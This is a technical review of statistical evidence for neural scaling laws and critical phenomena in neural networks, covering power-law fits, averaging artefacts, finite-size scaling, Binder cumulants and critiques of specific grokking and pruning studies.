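The January 2026 study of random walks on graphs by Barkeshli and colleagues relies on this kind of comparison. They fitted a power law with offset to the loss of small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, separately against the amount of data and model size. To validate the form, they compared it with an exponential with offset, which also has three constants. They report that the power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller for the fits against data and, with one exception, 5 to 100 times smaller for the fits against model size. Their published averages imply a wider range for the fits against data, from about 6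 times smaller for one set of language models to 390 times smaller for artificial text generated from word-pair frequencies. For the random graphs, the range is 24 to 59 times (own calculation).

These ratios are good evidence against a simple exponential approach to the floor, in which each added token or parameter would shrink the excess by the same factor. They do not exclude a stretched exponential, a logarithm or a broken power law, which the study did not fit. The comparison used the same points for fitting and scoring, although Barkeshli and colleagues say that such fits are meant to extrapolate over several orders of magnitude. They add that the fitted constants were sensitive to the fit range in nearly all cases, and that optimising the training separately for each model size might remove the power law in model size.

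The study concludes that the loss can follow a power law even when the data do not, but this conclusion is only as strong as the evidence that the loss follows one. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law research, recommends that authors state the principles from which they derived their formula, and a derivation would help support the power law here. Barkeshli and colleagues derive a formula for a simpler learner that counts how often each step of the walk occurs. Its excess loss falls as 1/D, where D is the number of tokens. On the main random graph, however, the transformers' exponent averaged 0.75 rather than 1, so counting alone does not explain their loss curve.

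Barkeshli and colleagues did test held-out data on the Chinchilla runs. They fitted the standard five-parameter formula, a small neural network and a kernel regression (a smoothing method) to a random 80 per cent of the data. On the remaining 20 per cent, the network and the regression had almost half the formula's squared error. But randomly chosen runs lie among the fitted ones, so this tests interpolation. Far beyond the data in both model size and tokens, the kernel regression would predict the average loss of the fitted runs (own calculation). They used the neural network only within the measured range, where this problem does not arise.

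### Power laws made by averaging

A power law can also be real in an average and absent from everything that went into it. Suppose that a model's error on each task falls exponentially with training, as e^(−λx), and that the tasks have four different rates:

| Rate λ | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 22% |
| 0.01 | 7% |
| 0.001 | 2% |

The average error is 54 per cent at x = 1, 16 per cent at x = 10 and 4.4 per cent at x = 100. A straight line fitted to five evenly spaced points on logarithmic axes gives an exponent of 0.55 and an R-squared of 0.998, although no individual task follows a power law. The average stops resembling a power law once only the slowest tasks are left. At x = 10,000 the true average is nearly 4,000 times lower than the line predicts (own calculation).

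Spread-out rates alone do not produce a power law. In this example, the share of tasks falls by a factor of about three with each tenfold drop in the rate. If all four groups were equally large, the average would fall by roughly the same amount per decade, so the curve would be logarithmic (own calculation).

Psychologists met this problem with curves for learning and forgetting. According to Evans, Brown and colleagues, in *Refining the Law of Practice*, early work favoured a power law for how people speed up with practice, but later work showed that the power law came from averaging over people whose individual curves were closer to exponential. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* describes a reanalysis of 475 people in 24 experiments on learning skills, where an exponential fitted better in more than 80 per cent of individual cases. Its own experiment, on memory in the sense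 of balance, showed the same effect. The power function's typical error was 31 per cent larger than the exponential's when curves were fitted to individuals, but the difference was negligible when a single curve was fitted to all 921 data points.

Anderson (1999) reports another objection from that dispute, which was that most fits had left out the intercept and an exponential might fit better with it included. The intercept plays the same role as the irreducible loss. An average can also mislead when the individual curves are not exponential. Kornell and Bjork (2025), in *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates*, consider memories that fade at a constant rate and become unavailable below a threshold. If their initial strengths follow a bell curve, the share recalled falls quickly while the peak of the bell curve crosses the threshold and slowly while a tail crosses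 it.

Earlier studies gave language models several attempts at each problem and found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law in the number of attempts, k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this is surprising. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. They confirmed this exponential fall for each of 128 mathematics problems.

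The power law comes from the very hard problems. Let the density of success probabilities near zero be C·p^(b−1). For large k, the average failure rate is then

∫ (1 − p)^k·C·p^(b−1) dp ≈ C·∫ e^(−kp)·p^(b−1) dp = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. When failures are rare, the negative logarithm of the success rate is nearly equal to the failure rate, so it follows the same law. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: a power law with exponent b requires a density of this form near zero. For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1), or 10 per cent after nine attempts. A problem with p = 0.5 would by then have a failure rate of 0.2 per cent (own calculation).

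The explanation also accounts for an exception. When researchers repeatedly tried to make models answer harmful requests, the curve for Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law. Every request succeeded against this model within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no tail of very hard cases.

The aggregate law is still useful for predicting the benchmark average. In artificial data, fitting the distribution of p and calculating the curve from it recovered the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of an ordinary line fit. But the exponent describes how difficulty varies among problems, and gives little information about how a model improves on any one of them. The failure rate on a finite benchmark must also stop following a power law eventually, because the benchmark has a hardest problem. The failure rate then decays exponentially if that problem is solvable, or levels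 off at a floor if it isn't.

A language model's loss is an average over many tokens, so the same caution applies. Plotting the loss separately for different kinds of token would show whether each kind has the same exponent as the average.

### How well fitted curves extrapolate

In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024), Choshen, Zhang and Andreas ran the broadest test of loss forecasts. They collected data on 485 published models and estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws. Within each family of similar models, they held out the models with the most parameters, fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller ones, and measured the error in the predicted loss.

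The best error typically obtained from the fitted curves was about 4 per cent, close to the variation of up to 3.5 per cent between training runs that differ only in their random starting point. Assuming that the largest model would do no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18 per cent, so the fitted curves clearly added information. In the Pythia family, forecasts remained reliable for a model 34 times larger than those in the fit.

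For some model families, including Pythia and OPT, the error fell from above 15 per cent to between 4 and 10 per cent when Choshen and colleagues excluded data from the first 10 billion tokens of training. Borrowing the model-size constants from another family worked well in some cases, with an error below 1 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. But for the 175-billion-parameter OPT model, it gave errors of 37, 25 and 15 per cent when they extrapolated from models with up to 8.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters.

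An error of 4 per cent is small enough for many engineering decisions but too large to show which formula is right, since the wrong curve in the example above missed by only 6 per cent at ten times the fitted range. Choshen and colleagues used one formula for all their fits and did not try to determine which formula is right, though they suggest that others might fit better.

Caballero and colleagues compared five formulas on held-out data. The broken power law extrapolated best on 69 per cent of 72 image-classification tasks and 75 per cent of 20 language tasks. These percentages don't show how much the errors differed. On the five curves for language-model loss, the power law with offset missed the held-out values by 0.03 to 0.17 per cent and the broken power law by 0.04 to 0.10 per cent. Leaving out the offset raised the error to between 0.6 and 1.7 per cent. The break mattered more for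 five translation models, with errors of 1 to 6 per cent for the power law with offset and 0.1 to 1.7 per cent for the broken power law.

No formula can forecast a sharp break from data that end well before it. Caballero and colleagues trained transformers to add four-digit numbers, a task on which performance starts to improve much faster at about 415 training examples. Their formula predicted the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. In a noiseless simulation, it still needed points up to about 415. Averaging more training runs to reduce noise can therefore lower the requirement toward 415 examples, but not below it. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most methods return a single curve, although extrapolations are inherently uncertain.

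### From loss to task performance

Forecasts are less dependable for performance on particular tasks. A common method assumes that the task score is linear in some simple transformation of the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39 per cent) followed such a trend. On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend.

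The 39 per cent figure is rough. Lourie and colleagues sorted the curves into six categories but describe no formal test for doing so, and the tasks are not a random sample of what people use language models for. They also acknowledge that some of the irregular curves might become regular with better measurement.

In a comparison of two experimental set-ups, performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, changed direction with scale in one and followed a clean trend in the other. The set-ups differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one set-up showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Switching the text used to measure the loss from web pages to computer code could also reverse which training data seemed better for a task. A trend found in one set-up is therefore weak evidence that the same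 trend will appear in another, even on the same task.

### Forecasting with the wrong formula

Defenders of scaling laws usually argue that a forecast does not need the true formula. They are right over modest distances, because a smooth curve changes its slope gradually. The earlier example fitted a straight line to a curve whose slope averages 0.076 but doubles over three decades. The line misses the loss by about 3 per cent at the end of the data. If the slope keeps changing at the same rate, the error grows to 11 per cent one decade beyond the data and 25 per cent two decades beyond it (own calculation). A formula that allows for some of the bend will usually forecast better.

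A company planning a model ten times larger than its last may find such an error acceptable, especially if similar forecasts have worked before. But accurate forecasts are much weaker evidence that the constants in the formula are right. In the table of invented fits, the stretched exponential came within 6 per cent at ten times the fitted range, but it put the floor at 1.19 instead of 1 (own calculation). Anyone who took that floor as the unpredictability of text would overestimate it by 19 per cent, and would conclude that further scaling could barely reduce the loss when it could still remove more than a tenth of what remained.

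## Measuring a critical point from networks of finite size

You can forecast a loss curve without knowing whether the network has a phase transition, but you can't claim that the network is critical without knowing this. A steep curve at a single network size is no evidence of criticality, because at any one size a crossover looks the same as a transition rounded off by finite size. Only the rounded transition's width shrinks towards zero as the network grows.

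The best-known dispute about steep curves began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which described abilities that appear in larger models but not in smaller ones. In response, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps came from the choice of metric, since an exact-match score can jump while the probability of the right answer rises smoothly. Later work, including *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), found jumps that persist under continuous metrics, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that metric choice explains some reported cases but not all.

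### The procedure

Physicists distinguish a transition from a crossover by finite-size scaling:

1. Choose a size variable L that enlarges one family of systems and leaves everything else unchanged.
2. Choose an order parameter m, which should be near zero in one phase and clearly nonzero in the other.
3. Measure m against the control parameter g at several sizes, with many runs at each, and check that the curves steepen as L grows.
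4. Check whether the Binder cumulant, a ratio of averages of m, gives curves that cross at the same g for all sizes.
5. Test whether the peak in the fluctuations of m keeps growing with L or levels off.
6. Only then fit critical exponents by data collapse.

The size variable is easy to choose for a magnet, where one adds more atoms of the same kind. It is also fairly clear for an associative memory, a network that stores patterns in the connections between N neurons. One can increase N and compare networks at the same load, which is the number of patterns per neuron. *Do Hopfield Networks Dream of Stored Patterns?* (2026) did this and found that the Binder curves crossed at nearly the same load for every N. But a language model can grow in width, depth, data or training time, and researchers have not agreed on which of these corresponds to L.

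Comparing unrelated models makes this worse. In *Latent Object Permanence*, Alpay and Kilictas (2026) looked for a transition between early and late layers in Qwen, Gemma, Llama, SOLAR-derived and MiroThinker models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. These families differ in architecture, training and size, and any of the three differences could explain why the largest model behaves differently. Alpay and Kilictas state the usual scaling form as a hypothesis and report no exponents. Their main definition of the critical depth is the layer where the order parameter jumps most, but every curve has such a layer, whether or not there is a transition.

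Each size needs many runs because the outcome can depend strongly on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds and tested them on longer additions than those in the training data. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, successes and failures, even under a continuous measure of error. The share of successes rose gradually with size over most of the range. A plot with one run per size could therefore look smooth or show a sudden jump, depending on the seeds. The full distribution can also help identify the type of transition, since two separate clusters at the same g are expected when phases coexist at a first-order transition.

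### The scaling form and the Binder cumulant

Near a continuous transition, size should matter only through the ratio of L to the correlation length ξ, which grows as |g − g_c|^(−ν). This leads to the scaling form

m = L^(−β/ν)·F((g − g_c)·L^(1/ν)),

where g_c is the critical point and F is the same function for every size. If F(x) grows as x^β for large x, the powers of L cancel and m is proportional to (g − g_c)^β, the law for an infinite system. At g_c itself, m falls as L^(−β/ν). The width of the steep region shrinks as L^(−1/ν).

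The Binder cumulant is

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets stand for averages over runs or over time. Every factor of m contributes L^(−β/ν), so the numerator and denominator contain the same power of L, and it cancels. U then depends only on (g − g_c)·L^(1/ν). At g_c this is zero for every size, so all the curves meet there, and one can locate the critical point without knowing any exponent. In a magnet, U approaches 0 in the disordered phase, where m has a Gaussian distribution around zero, and 2/3 in the ordered phase, where m is close to one of two opposite values.

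The usual measure of fluctuations is the susceptibility χ = L^d·(⟨m²⟩ − ⟨m⟩²), where d is the number of dimensions. Its peak grows as L^(γ/ν) at a continuous transition, where γ is another critical exponent, and as L^d at a first-order transition, but levels off at a crossover.

The scaling form is exact only for very large systems. Smaller ones need corrections,

m = L^(−β/ν)·[F(x) + L^(−ω)·F₁(x) + …], with x = (g − g_c)·L^(1/ν),

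where ω sets how fast the corrections die out. They can matter a great deal when the main exponent is small. In the standard two-dimensional model of a magnet, β/ν is 0.125. Suppose that the correction at g_c raises m by 20 per cent at L = 50 and shrinks as 1/L. A line through the values at L = 50 and L = 400 then gives 0.20 instead of 0.125 (own calculation).

Corrections also shift the Binder crossings, so careful studies track this drift. *Unconventional Quantum Criticality in Long-Range Spin-1 Chains* (2026) compared each chain with one twice as long and fitted the drift of the crossing with a correction exponent. Two different quantities both gave a critical point of 2.49. The paper used only the largest chains, with 256 to 1,024 sites, for the collapse.

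### A misplaced critical point

Any error in g_c carries over to the exponents. Let m equal t^β exactly, where t is the true distance from the critical point, and suppose that the analyst places that point 0.02 too close to the data. The measured distance is then s = t − 0.02, and the local slope on logarithmic axes is

β·s/(s + 0.02).

Over a fit from s = 0.05 to s = 0.5, the local slope rises from 0.71β to 0.96β, and the line between the end points has a slope of 0.87β. If the error has the opposite sign, the local slope falls from 1.67β to 1.04β, and the line has a slope of 1.20β (own calculation). An uncertainty of 0.02 in the critical point can therefore make the estimate of β 13 per cent too low or 20 per cent too high, even without noise.

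A wrong g_c is hard to see in the plot. In the first case the local slopes differ by a factor of 1.35, yet judging by the earlier table of R-squared values, a straight line still accounts for about 99.9 per cent of the variance. Choosing the g_c that makes the points look straightest does not fix this, because corrections to scaling bend the curve even at the true g_c, and a wrong g_c can cancel that bend.

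The standard error of the slope doesn't include this uncertainty. *The impact of the path ensemble on path percolation* (2026) says that its published errors cover only the regression and leave out systematic effects of finite size. *Probing Criticality Using GMM-Based Potentials* (2026) uses a jackknife, which leaves out one simulation chain at a time and repeats the entire analysis, including the estimate of the critical point. The error bars on its exponents therefore also reflect the statistical uncertainty in that point. The paper also drops the small lattices.

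### Data collapse and how to measure it

Data collapse uses all the sizes at once. The analyst plots m·L^(β/ν) against (g − g_c)·L^(1/ν) and adjusts the exponents until the curves for different sizes overlap. People often judge the overlap by eye.

Bhattacharjee and Seno, in *A Measure of data-collapse for scaling*, quantify how well curves collapse instead of judging it by eye. They take the rescaled curve for one size as the reference, interpolate between its points, and measure how far the points for the other sizes lie from it wherever the curves overlap. They repeat this with every size as the reference and average the distances. They then choose the exponents that minimise this average and estimate the error bars from the width of the minimum.

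They tested this on two models with exact solutions, using noise-free data from systems of size 10 to 90. In the first model, both exponents have magnitude 1, and the method gave 0.997 ± 0.04 and 0.98 ± 0.06. When they generated the data from the scaling function itself, which has no corrections, the error bars shrank to 0.004 and the remaining mismatch fell by a factor of about 160 (own calculation). In the second model, the method gave 0.945 ± 0.02 for an exponent of magnitude 1, which is off by nearly three error bars. So the width of the minimum does not reliably cover the bias from small systems.

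The first model's data collapse very well even though its transition is first-order, so a good collapse does not show that a transition is continuous. A large enough exponent on the vertical axis can also make a poor collapse score well, because it shrinks all the rescaled values, and therefore the distances between curves, towards zero (own calculation). To prevent this, the analyst must either keep the search near sensible exponents or divide each distance by its statistical error.

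Dividing the mismatch between the curves by its expected error, then squaring and averaging, gives roughly the reduced chi-squared, which should be close to 1. A much larger value means that the curves do not coincide within their errors, and a much smaller one means that the error bars are too wide or the fit is too flexible.

### Grokking in modular addition

*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies most of this procedure to grokking. The network learns to add two numbers modulo a prime p. The control parameter f is the fraction of the p² possible sums used for training. When f is large enough, the network eventually gets the remaining sums right.

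They use p as the size variable and keep the network and optimizer fixed, reasoning that a larger p enlarges the same task, while changing width or depth would change the model. The renormalization study of grokking, *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, also uses p as the system size. Restricting p to primes keeps the algebra of the task the same at every size. The order parameter m is computed from the network's internal signals on sums it has not trained on. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the variance in the five strongest directions to the variance in all the others, so it rises when the signals concentrate in a few directions.

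The experiment used a coarse grid first and then a finer one near the apparent transition, with 50 seeds for every combination of p and f, for a total of 9,800 training runs (own calculation).

| | Coarse grid | Near-critical grid |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| Training fractions | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Binder crossing | f = 0.390 | f = 0.418 |
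| Spread of crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC difference in favour of growth | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest U, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.00 ± 0.16 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The curves of m steepened as p grew, and the Binder crossings showed no significant drift with size within either grid. This is much better evidence than a steep curve at one p. But the two estimates of the critical fraction differ by 0.028, more than the spread on the finer grid. The point f = 0.44 lies 0.050 above the first estimate but only 0.022 above the second (own calculation), so an exponent fitted to the distance from the critical point would depend heavily on which estimate the analyst used.

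The crossings themselves require some caution. In a magnet, symmetry fixes the zero of m. Here m is zero when the five strongest directions contain exactly half the variance, which has no special meaning, and counting ten directions instead of five would move it. U depends on where the zero is. If m has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, then

U = 2/(3·(1 + s²/μ²)²),

so two sizes cross wherever their relative spreads s/μ are equal, and adding a constant to m generally moves that point (own calculation). Bi and colleagues call U "Binder-like" for this reason. They argue that crossings remain valid if m obeys the scaling form, which is correct, but the scaling form leaves no room for an added constant. In their checks, counting three directions gave the same picture as counting five, while counting ten weakened it.

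Training time may also affect the result. Each run lasted at most 40,000 steps, with 512 examples per step. At f = 0.4, that is about 18,000 passes through the training data for p = 53 but only 325 for p = 397 (own calculation). Bi and colleagues averaged m over the last 40 checkpoints to capture the settled state. But systems usually settle slowly near a transition, and a run that would have grokked after the step limit would count as disordered.

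#### Whether one saturating rival is enough

To rule out a crossover, Bi and colleagues compared two formulas for the peak susceptibility, each with two constants: a power law in p and a saturating curve, A·(1 − e^(−bp)). With one point per prime, the AIC differences imply that the saturating curve's mean squared error was 2.4 times the power law's on the coarse grid and 16 times on the finer one (own calculation).

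This result is only as strong as the alternative the power law was tested against, and A·(1 − e^(−bp)) is quite a weak one because it can never rise faster than in proportion to p. If the peaks rise faster than that, the power law fits better whether or not they eventually level off. For example, the curve p²/(p² + 1000²) describes a crossover, since it levels off at large p. Yet fitting both formulas to its exact values at the six primes of the finer grid gives an AIC difference of about 40 in favour of the power law (own calculation). Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a simple null and not every possible crossover. An alternative whose initial slope on a log-log plot is free would make the comparison fairer, though in this example the curve would clearly flatten only at primes of about 1,000.

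They also define susceptibility in an unusual way, multiplying the variance of m by the number of seeds, which is always 50, instead of by the system size. According to the scaling form, the variance alone should change as p^(−2β/ν), so for a positive β it should shrink as p grows (own calculation). If the variance grows instead, the range of m must be widening with p. The logarithm in the definition of m allows this, but such growth is not the divergence that the standard theory describes.

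#### Why they claimed no exponents

Bi and colleagues left the order of the transition open because the evidence was contradictory. On the coarse grid, the lowest value of U was consistent with zero, which they read as leaning towards a continuous transition. On the finer grid, it turned negative for the two largest primes, as expected from coexisting phases. A value of −0.67 would arise if a fifth of the seeds had a large m and the rest had an m of zero (own calculation). But such a split would produce two clusters, and the seeds formed only one.

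They also tried data collapse, but the result depended on the method. One version had a reduced chi-squared below 0.01, which they took as a sign of overfitting or too narrow a range of sizes. Estimates of 1/ν from pairs of sizes ranged from 0.5 to 3.0. The primes from 53 to 397 span less than a factor of ten, which is too little to estimate a correction exponent along with the other exponents. They claimed a transition-like change, but not any exponents or a universality class. This seems the right decision, though the rival model was weak, so even the claim against a crossover is less secure than an AIC difference of 16.8 suggests.

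### Two fits to a pruning transition

Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026) drew a stronger conclusion from a similar range of sizes in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and switched off random neurons, a technique called dropout, during both training and testing. The size variable N was the number of training images, from 10,000 to 60,000. The control parameter g was the share of neurons switched off during testing.

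They describe the loss as a power law in N whose exponent depends on g. The exponent is negative at low g, where more data lowers the loss, and positive at high g, where more data raises it. With a training dropout of 0.1, the curves for different N cross near g = 0.6.

Pan and colleagues compared the standard scaling form, in which the loss depends on (g − g_c)·N^(1/ν), with one in which it depends on (g − g_c)·(ln N)^(1/σ). The second form comes from the Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless (BKT) transition of two-dimensional magnets. Near that transition, the correlation length has an essential singularity, growing as exp(a/|g − g_c|^σ), which is faster than any power of 1/|g − g_c|. In the original BKT theory, σ is 1/2. The last column below was calculated for this report, and the other columns give the published values.

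| Training dropout | σ, BKT-like fit | Reduced chi-squared | ν, standard fit | Reduced chi-squared | σ × 10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 26.6 | 8.1 | 27.4 | 8.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 115 | 11 | 114 | 11.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 184 | 9 | 185 | 9.1 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 106 | 10 | 106 | 10.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 188 | 8 | 181 | 8.1 |

Pan and colleagues prefer the BKT-like form, partly because it collapses the data better on average. But over these five settings the average chi-squared is 124 for the BKT-like form and 123 for the standard one (own calculation). Neither form fits within the errors. Even at the best setting, a typical point is about five times its expected error away from the common curve.

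Their other argument is that ν is very large, and the BKT form is the limit of infinite ν. The last column shows why a large ν is not separate evidence for the BKT form. Over a short range of N, (ln N)^(1/σ) is almost exactly a power of N with exponent 1/(σ·ln N), so the standard fit must return ν ≈ σ·ln N. In the middle of the range ln N is 10.1, and σ times 10.1 matches all five fitted values of ν. With σ = 0.8 and ν = 8.1, the two rescaling factors, set equal at N = 10,000, differ by at most about 0.6 per cent up to N = 60,000. The difference would reach 10 per cent only at about 2.5 million images (own calculation), and the data set has 60,000 for training.

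There may not be a transition at all. Suppose that the loss is A(g)·N^(α(g)), with A and α both perfectly smooth, and that α passes through zero at g_c. Near that point, α ≈ a·(g − g_c) and ln A is also roughly linear in g, so

ln(loss) ≈ constant + a·(g − g_c)·ln(N/N₀),

where N₀ is a constant. The curves cross close to g_c and collapse under the BKT-like form with σ = 1, although nothing diverges (own calculation). The fitted values of σ lie between 0.8 and 1.1. Two of them, both 0.8 ± 0.1, are two error bars below 1, but Pan and colleagues fixed N₀ at 1. By the same approximation as before, setting it to 10 would raise 0.8 to about 1.04 (own calculation).

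This smooth formula is a natural null model for their data, since it uses only the power laws they report. To rule it out, they would need a quantity whose fluctuations grow with N, or a slope that steepens faster than ln N. Their other candidate, the classification accuracy, fell too gradually for them to locate a critical point from it.

### When theory supplies the critical point

Calculating the critical point in advance removes much of this freedom. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear "student" network that learns to imitate a "teacher" whose weight matrix contains a single direction. The student starts with random weights of variance σ_W²/D, where D is the number of inputs. A training step of size ε multiplies the random part by 1 − ε and adds the teacher's direction with strength ε.

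According to random matrix theory, the teacher's direction produces an eigenvalue above the upper edge of the random ones only if

ε² > √r·σ_W²·(1 − ε)²,

where r is the number of outputs divided by the number of inputs. Taking the square root and solving for ε gives the critical step size,

ε_c = 1/(1 + 1/(r^(1/4)·σ_W)).

For r = 0.5 and σ_W = 1, the critical value ε_c is 0.457 (own calculation). In the limit of large matrices, the student's strongest direction is unrelated to the teacher's when ε is below ε_c. Above ε_c, their squared overlap rises from zero, at first in proportion to ε − ε_c, so the theory also fixes β for this quantity.

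Park and colleagues then measured the overlap in simulations with 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 outputs. The Binder curves crossed at the predicted step size. These sizes also span less than a factor of ten, but here the crossing tests a value that the theory had already fixed. The pruning study had to use the same data to establish that there was a transition and to estimate its critical point and exponent.

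The exact prediction holds for a linear network with unlimited data. For networks with nonlinear units or several layers, the calculation mostly covers the first training step and the first layer. Park and colleagues found regions of good and bad training that resemble the predicted phases in a network trained to estimate people's ages from photographs. They say the universality class of the transition in practical networks remains unclear.

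## Relations between exponents, and when agreement is built in

Theory can predict how the exponents of a transition are related. These scaling relations are attractive as evidence of criticality because several exponents are less likely to fit together by coincidence than one is to fall near its expected value. But exponents can also satisfy a relation because of how they were calculated, or because of simple arithmetic that holds whether or not the system is critical.

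### Two numbers behind five exponents

The relations follow from one assumption about the free energy, the quantity whose derivatives give a system's measurable properties. Take a system in d dimensions at distance t from its critical point, with a field h that pushes its order parameter in one direction. Merge its sites into blocks that are b sites wide. There are now b^d times fewer sites, and the correlation length, counted in blocks, is b times shorter. A shorter correlation length means that the merged system looks further from its critical point. The assumption is that t and h grow as powers of b:

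f(t, h) = b^(−d)·f(b^(y_t)·t, b^(y_h)·h),

where f is the singular part of the free energy per site, and the numbers y_t and y_h characterise the transition.

Since b is arbitrary, one can choose it so that b^(y_t)·|t| = 1. This gives

f(t, h) = |t|^(d/y_t)·Φ(h/|t|^(y_h/y_t)),

where Φ depends on a single variable. Each derivative with respect to h now contributes a factor of |t|^(−y_h/y_t), and each derivative with respect to t lowers the power of |t| by one. The order parameter is a first derivative with respect to h, the susceptibility a second derivative with respect to h, and the specific heat a second derivative with respect to t. For δ, which describes the response to a field exactly at t = 0, one sets b^(y_h)·|h| = 1 instead. The last column applies the formulas to the standard two-dimensional magnet, which has d = 2, y_t = 1 and y_h = 15/8.

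| Exponent | Law it describes | Formula | Two-dimensional magnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Specific heat, t^(−α) | 2 − d/y_t | 0 |
| β | Order parameter, t^β | (d − y_h)/y_t | 1/8 |
| γ | Susceptibility, t^(−γ) | (2y_h − d)/y_t | 7/4 |
| δ | Order parameter at t = 0, h^(1/δ) | y_h/(d − y_h) | 15 |
| ν | Correlation length, t^(−ν) | 1/y_t | 1 |

Five exponents that depend on two numbers must satisfy three independent equations. Adding the formulas for α, γ and twice β makes y_t and y_h cancel, which gives the Rushbrooke relation,

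α + 2β + γ = 2.

Subtracting 1 from δ gives (2y_h − d)/(d − y_h), and multiplying this by β gives γ. This is the Widom relation,

γ = β(δ − 1).

Finally, both dν and 2 − α equal d/y_t, which is the Josephson relation,

dν = 2 − α.

The Josephson relation is the most demanding, because it involves the dimension and assumes that sites interact only over short distances.

### When a relation counts as evidence

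A scaling relation supports a claim of criticality only if the researcher measured its exponents separately, reported an error for each, and the exponents could have violated the relation. If someone measures y_t and y_h and calculates the five exponents from them, all three relations will hold exactly, even if y_t and y_h are meaningless. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents for the best model size and number of tokens likewise add up to 1 by construction.

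A relation between exponents is hard to violate when the exponents are imprecise. If α, β and γ each have an independent standard error of 0.1, the sum α + 2β + γ has a standard error of 0.24, so any sum between about 1.5 and 2.5 would agree with the Rushbrooke relation, α + 2β + γ = 2, within two standard errors (own calculation).

### Five exponents for grokking

The renormalisation study of grokking by Chen and colleagues contains both kinds of agreement. They trained 30 networks with 500 hidden neurons to add numbers modulo 97. To derive exponents, they needed to merge neighbouring neurons into blocks. Hidden neurons have no positions, so they calculated how strongly each pair interacts through the loss and arranged the neurons on a line with strongly coupled ones close together.

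Next they merged adjacent neurons in pairs. Before and after merging, they calculated the average coupling between nearest neighbours (K₁) and between next-nearest neighbours (K₂), the two numbers they used to describe the line. They did this at 13 epochs and five strengths of weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training and serves as the field h. A linear fit to these 65 cases gave a 2×2 matrix that converts the old couplings into the new ones. Its eigenvalues are 1.571 and −1.616. The base-2 logarithms of their magnitudes are y_h = 0.652 and y_t = 0.692, and setting d = 1, as for a line, gives the five exponents.

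As Chen and colleagues state, these derived exponents satisfy the scaling relations by construction. The evidence comes from comparing them with the exponents that they fitted directly to the training runs. The last column of the table uses 0.672 for both y_t and y_h (own calculation).

| Exponent | Direct fit | Data for the direct fit | Derived from the matrix | Derived from 0.672 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
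| α | 0.549 | Epochs 107–133 | 0.556 | 0.512 |
| β | 0.545 | Epochs 180–256 | 0.503 | 0.488 |
| γ | 0.480 | Epochs 153–171 | 0.438 | 0.512 |
| ν | 1.400 | Seven moduli | 1.444 | 1.488 |
| δ | 2.001 | Epoch 145, varying weight decay | 1.870 | 2.048 |

#### One number does the work of two

The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace here is −0.045, so the eigenvalues are almost equal and opposite, y_t and y_h are almost the same, and the theory effectively has only one number. Chen and colleagues mention the small trace only when they explain why one eigenvalue is negative. The square root of the determinant's magnitude is 1.593, whose base-2 logarithm is 0.672. Using 0.672 for both y_t and y_h reproduces all five direct exponents to within 12 per cent, with an average difference of 6.7 per cent, compared with 5.9 per cent for the published pair.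 Rounding it to 2/3 gives exponents of 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 3/2 and 2, and all five direct values lie within 10 per cent of these (own calculation).

Matching five measurements with one number is more impressive than matching them with two. But a match with one number is weak evidence that Chen and colleagues identified the two directions correctly, since swapping the labels "thermal" and "magnetic" would still leave every exponent within 19 per cent (own calculation).

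The match also needs a very precise matrix. Raising the magnetic eigenvalue by 1 per cent would raise the derived γ by more than 9 per cent, and raising it by 10 per cent would double δ (own calculation). The main text and appendices give no error for the matrix or its eigenvalues. The fit weights the 65 cases so heavily towards epoch 145 and a weight decay of 15 that they are equivalent to about 2.3 equally weighted cases, fewer than the three coefficients fitted for each row of the matrix (own calculation). This would be harmless if the couplings had almost no noise, but readers cannot check whether that is so. Chen and colleagues also do not explain how they chose the widths of the weighting window, 2.833 epochs and 0.410 units of weight decay.

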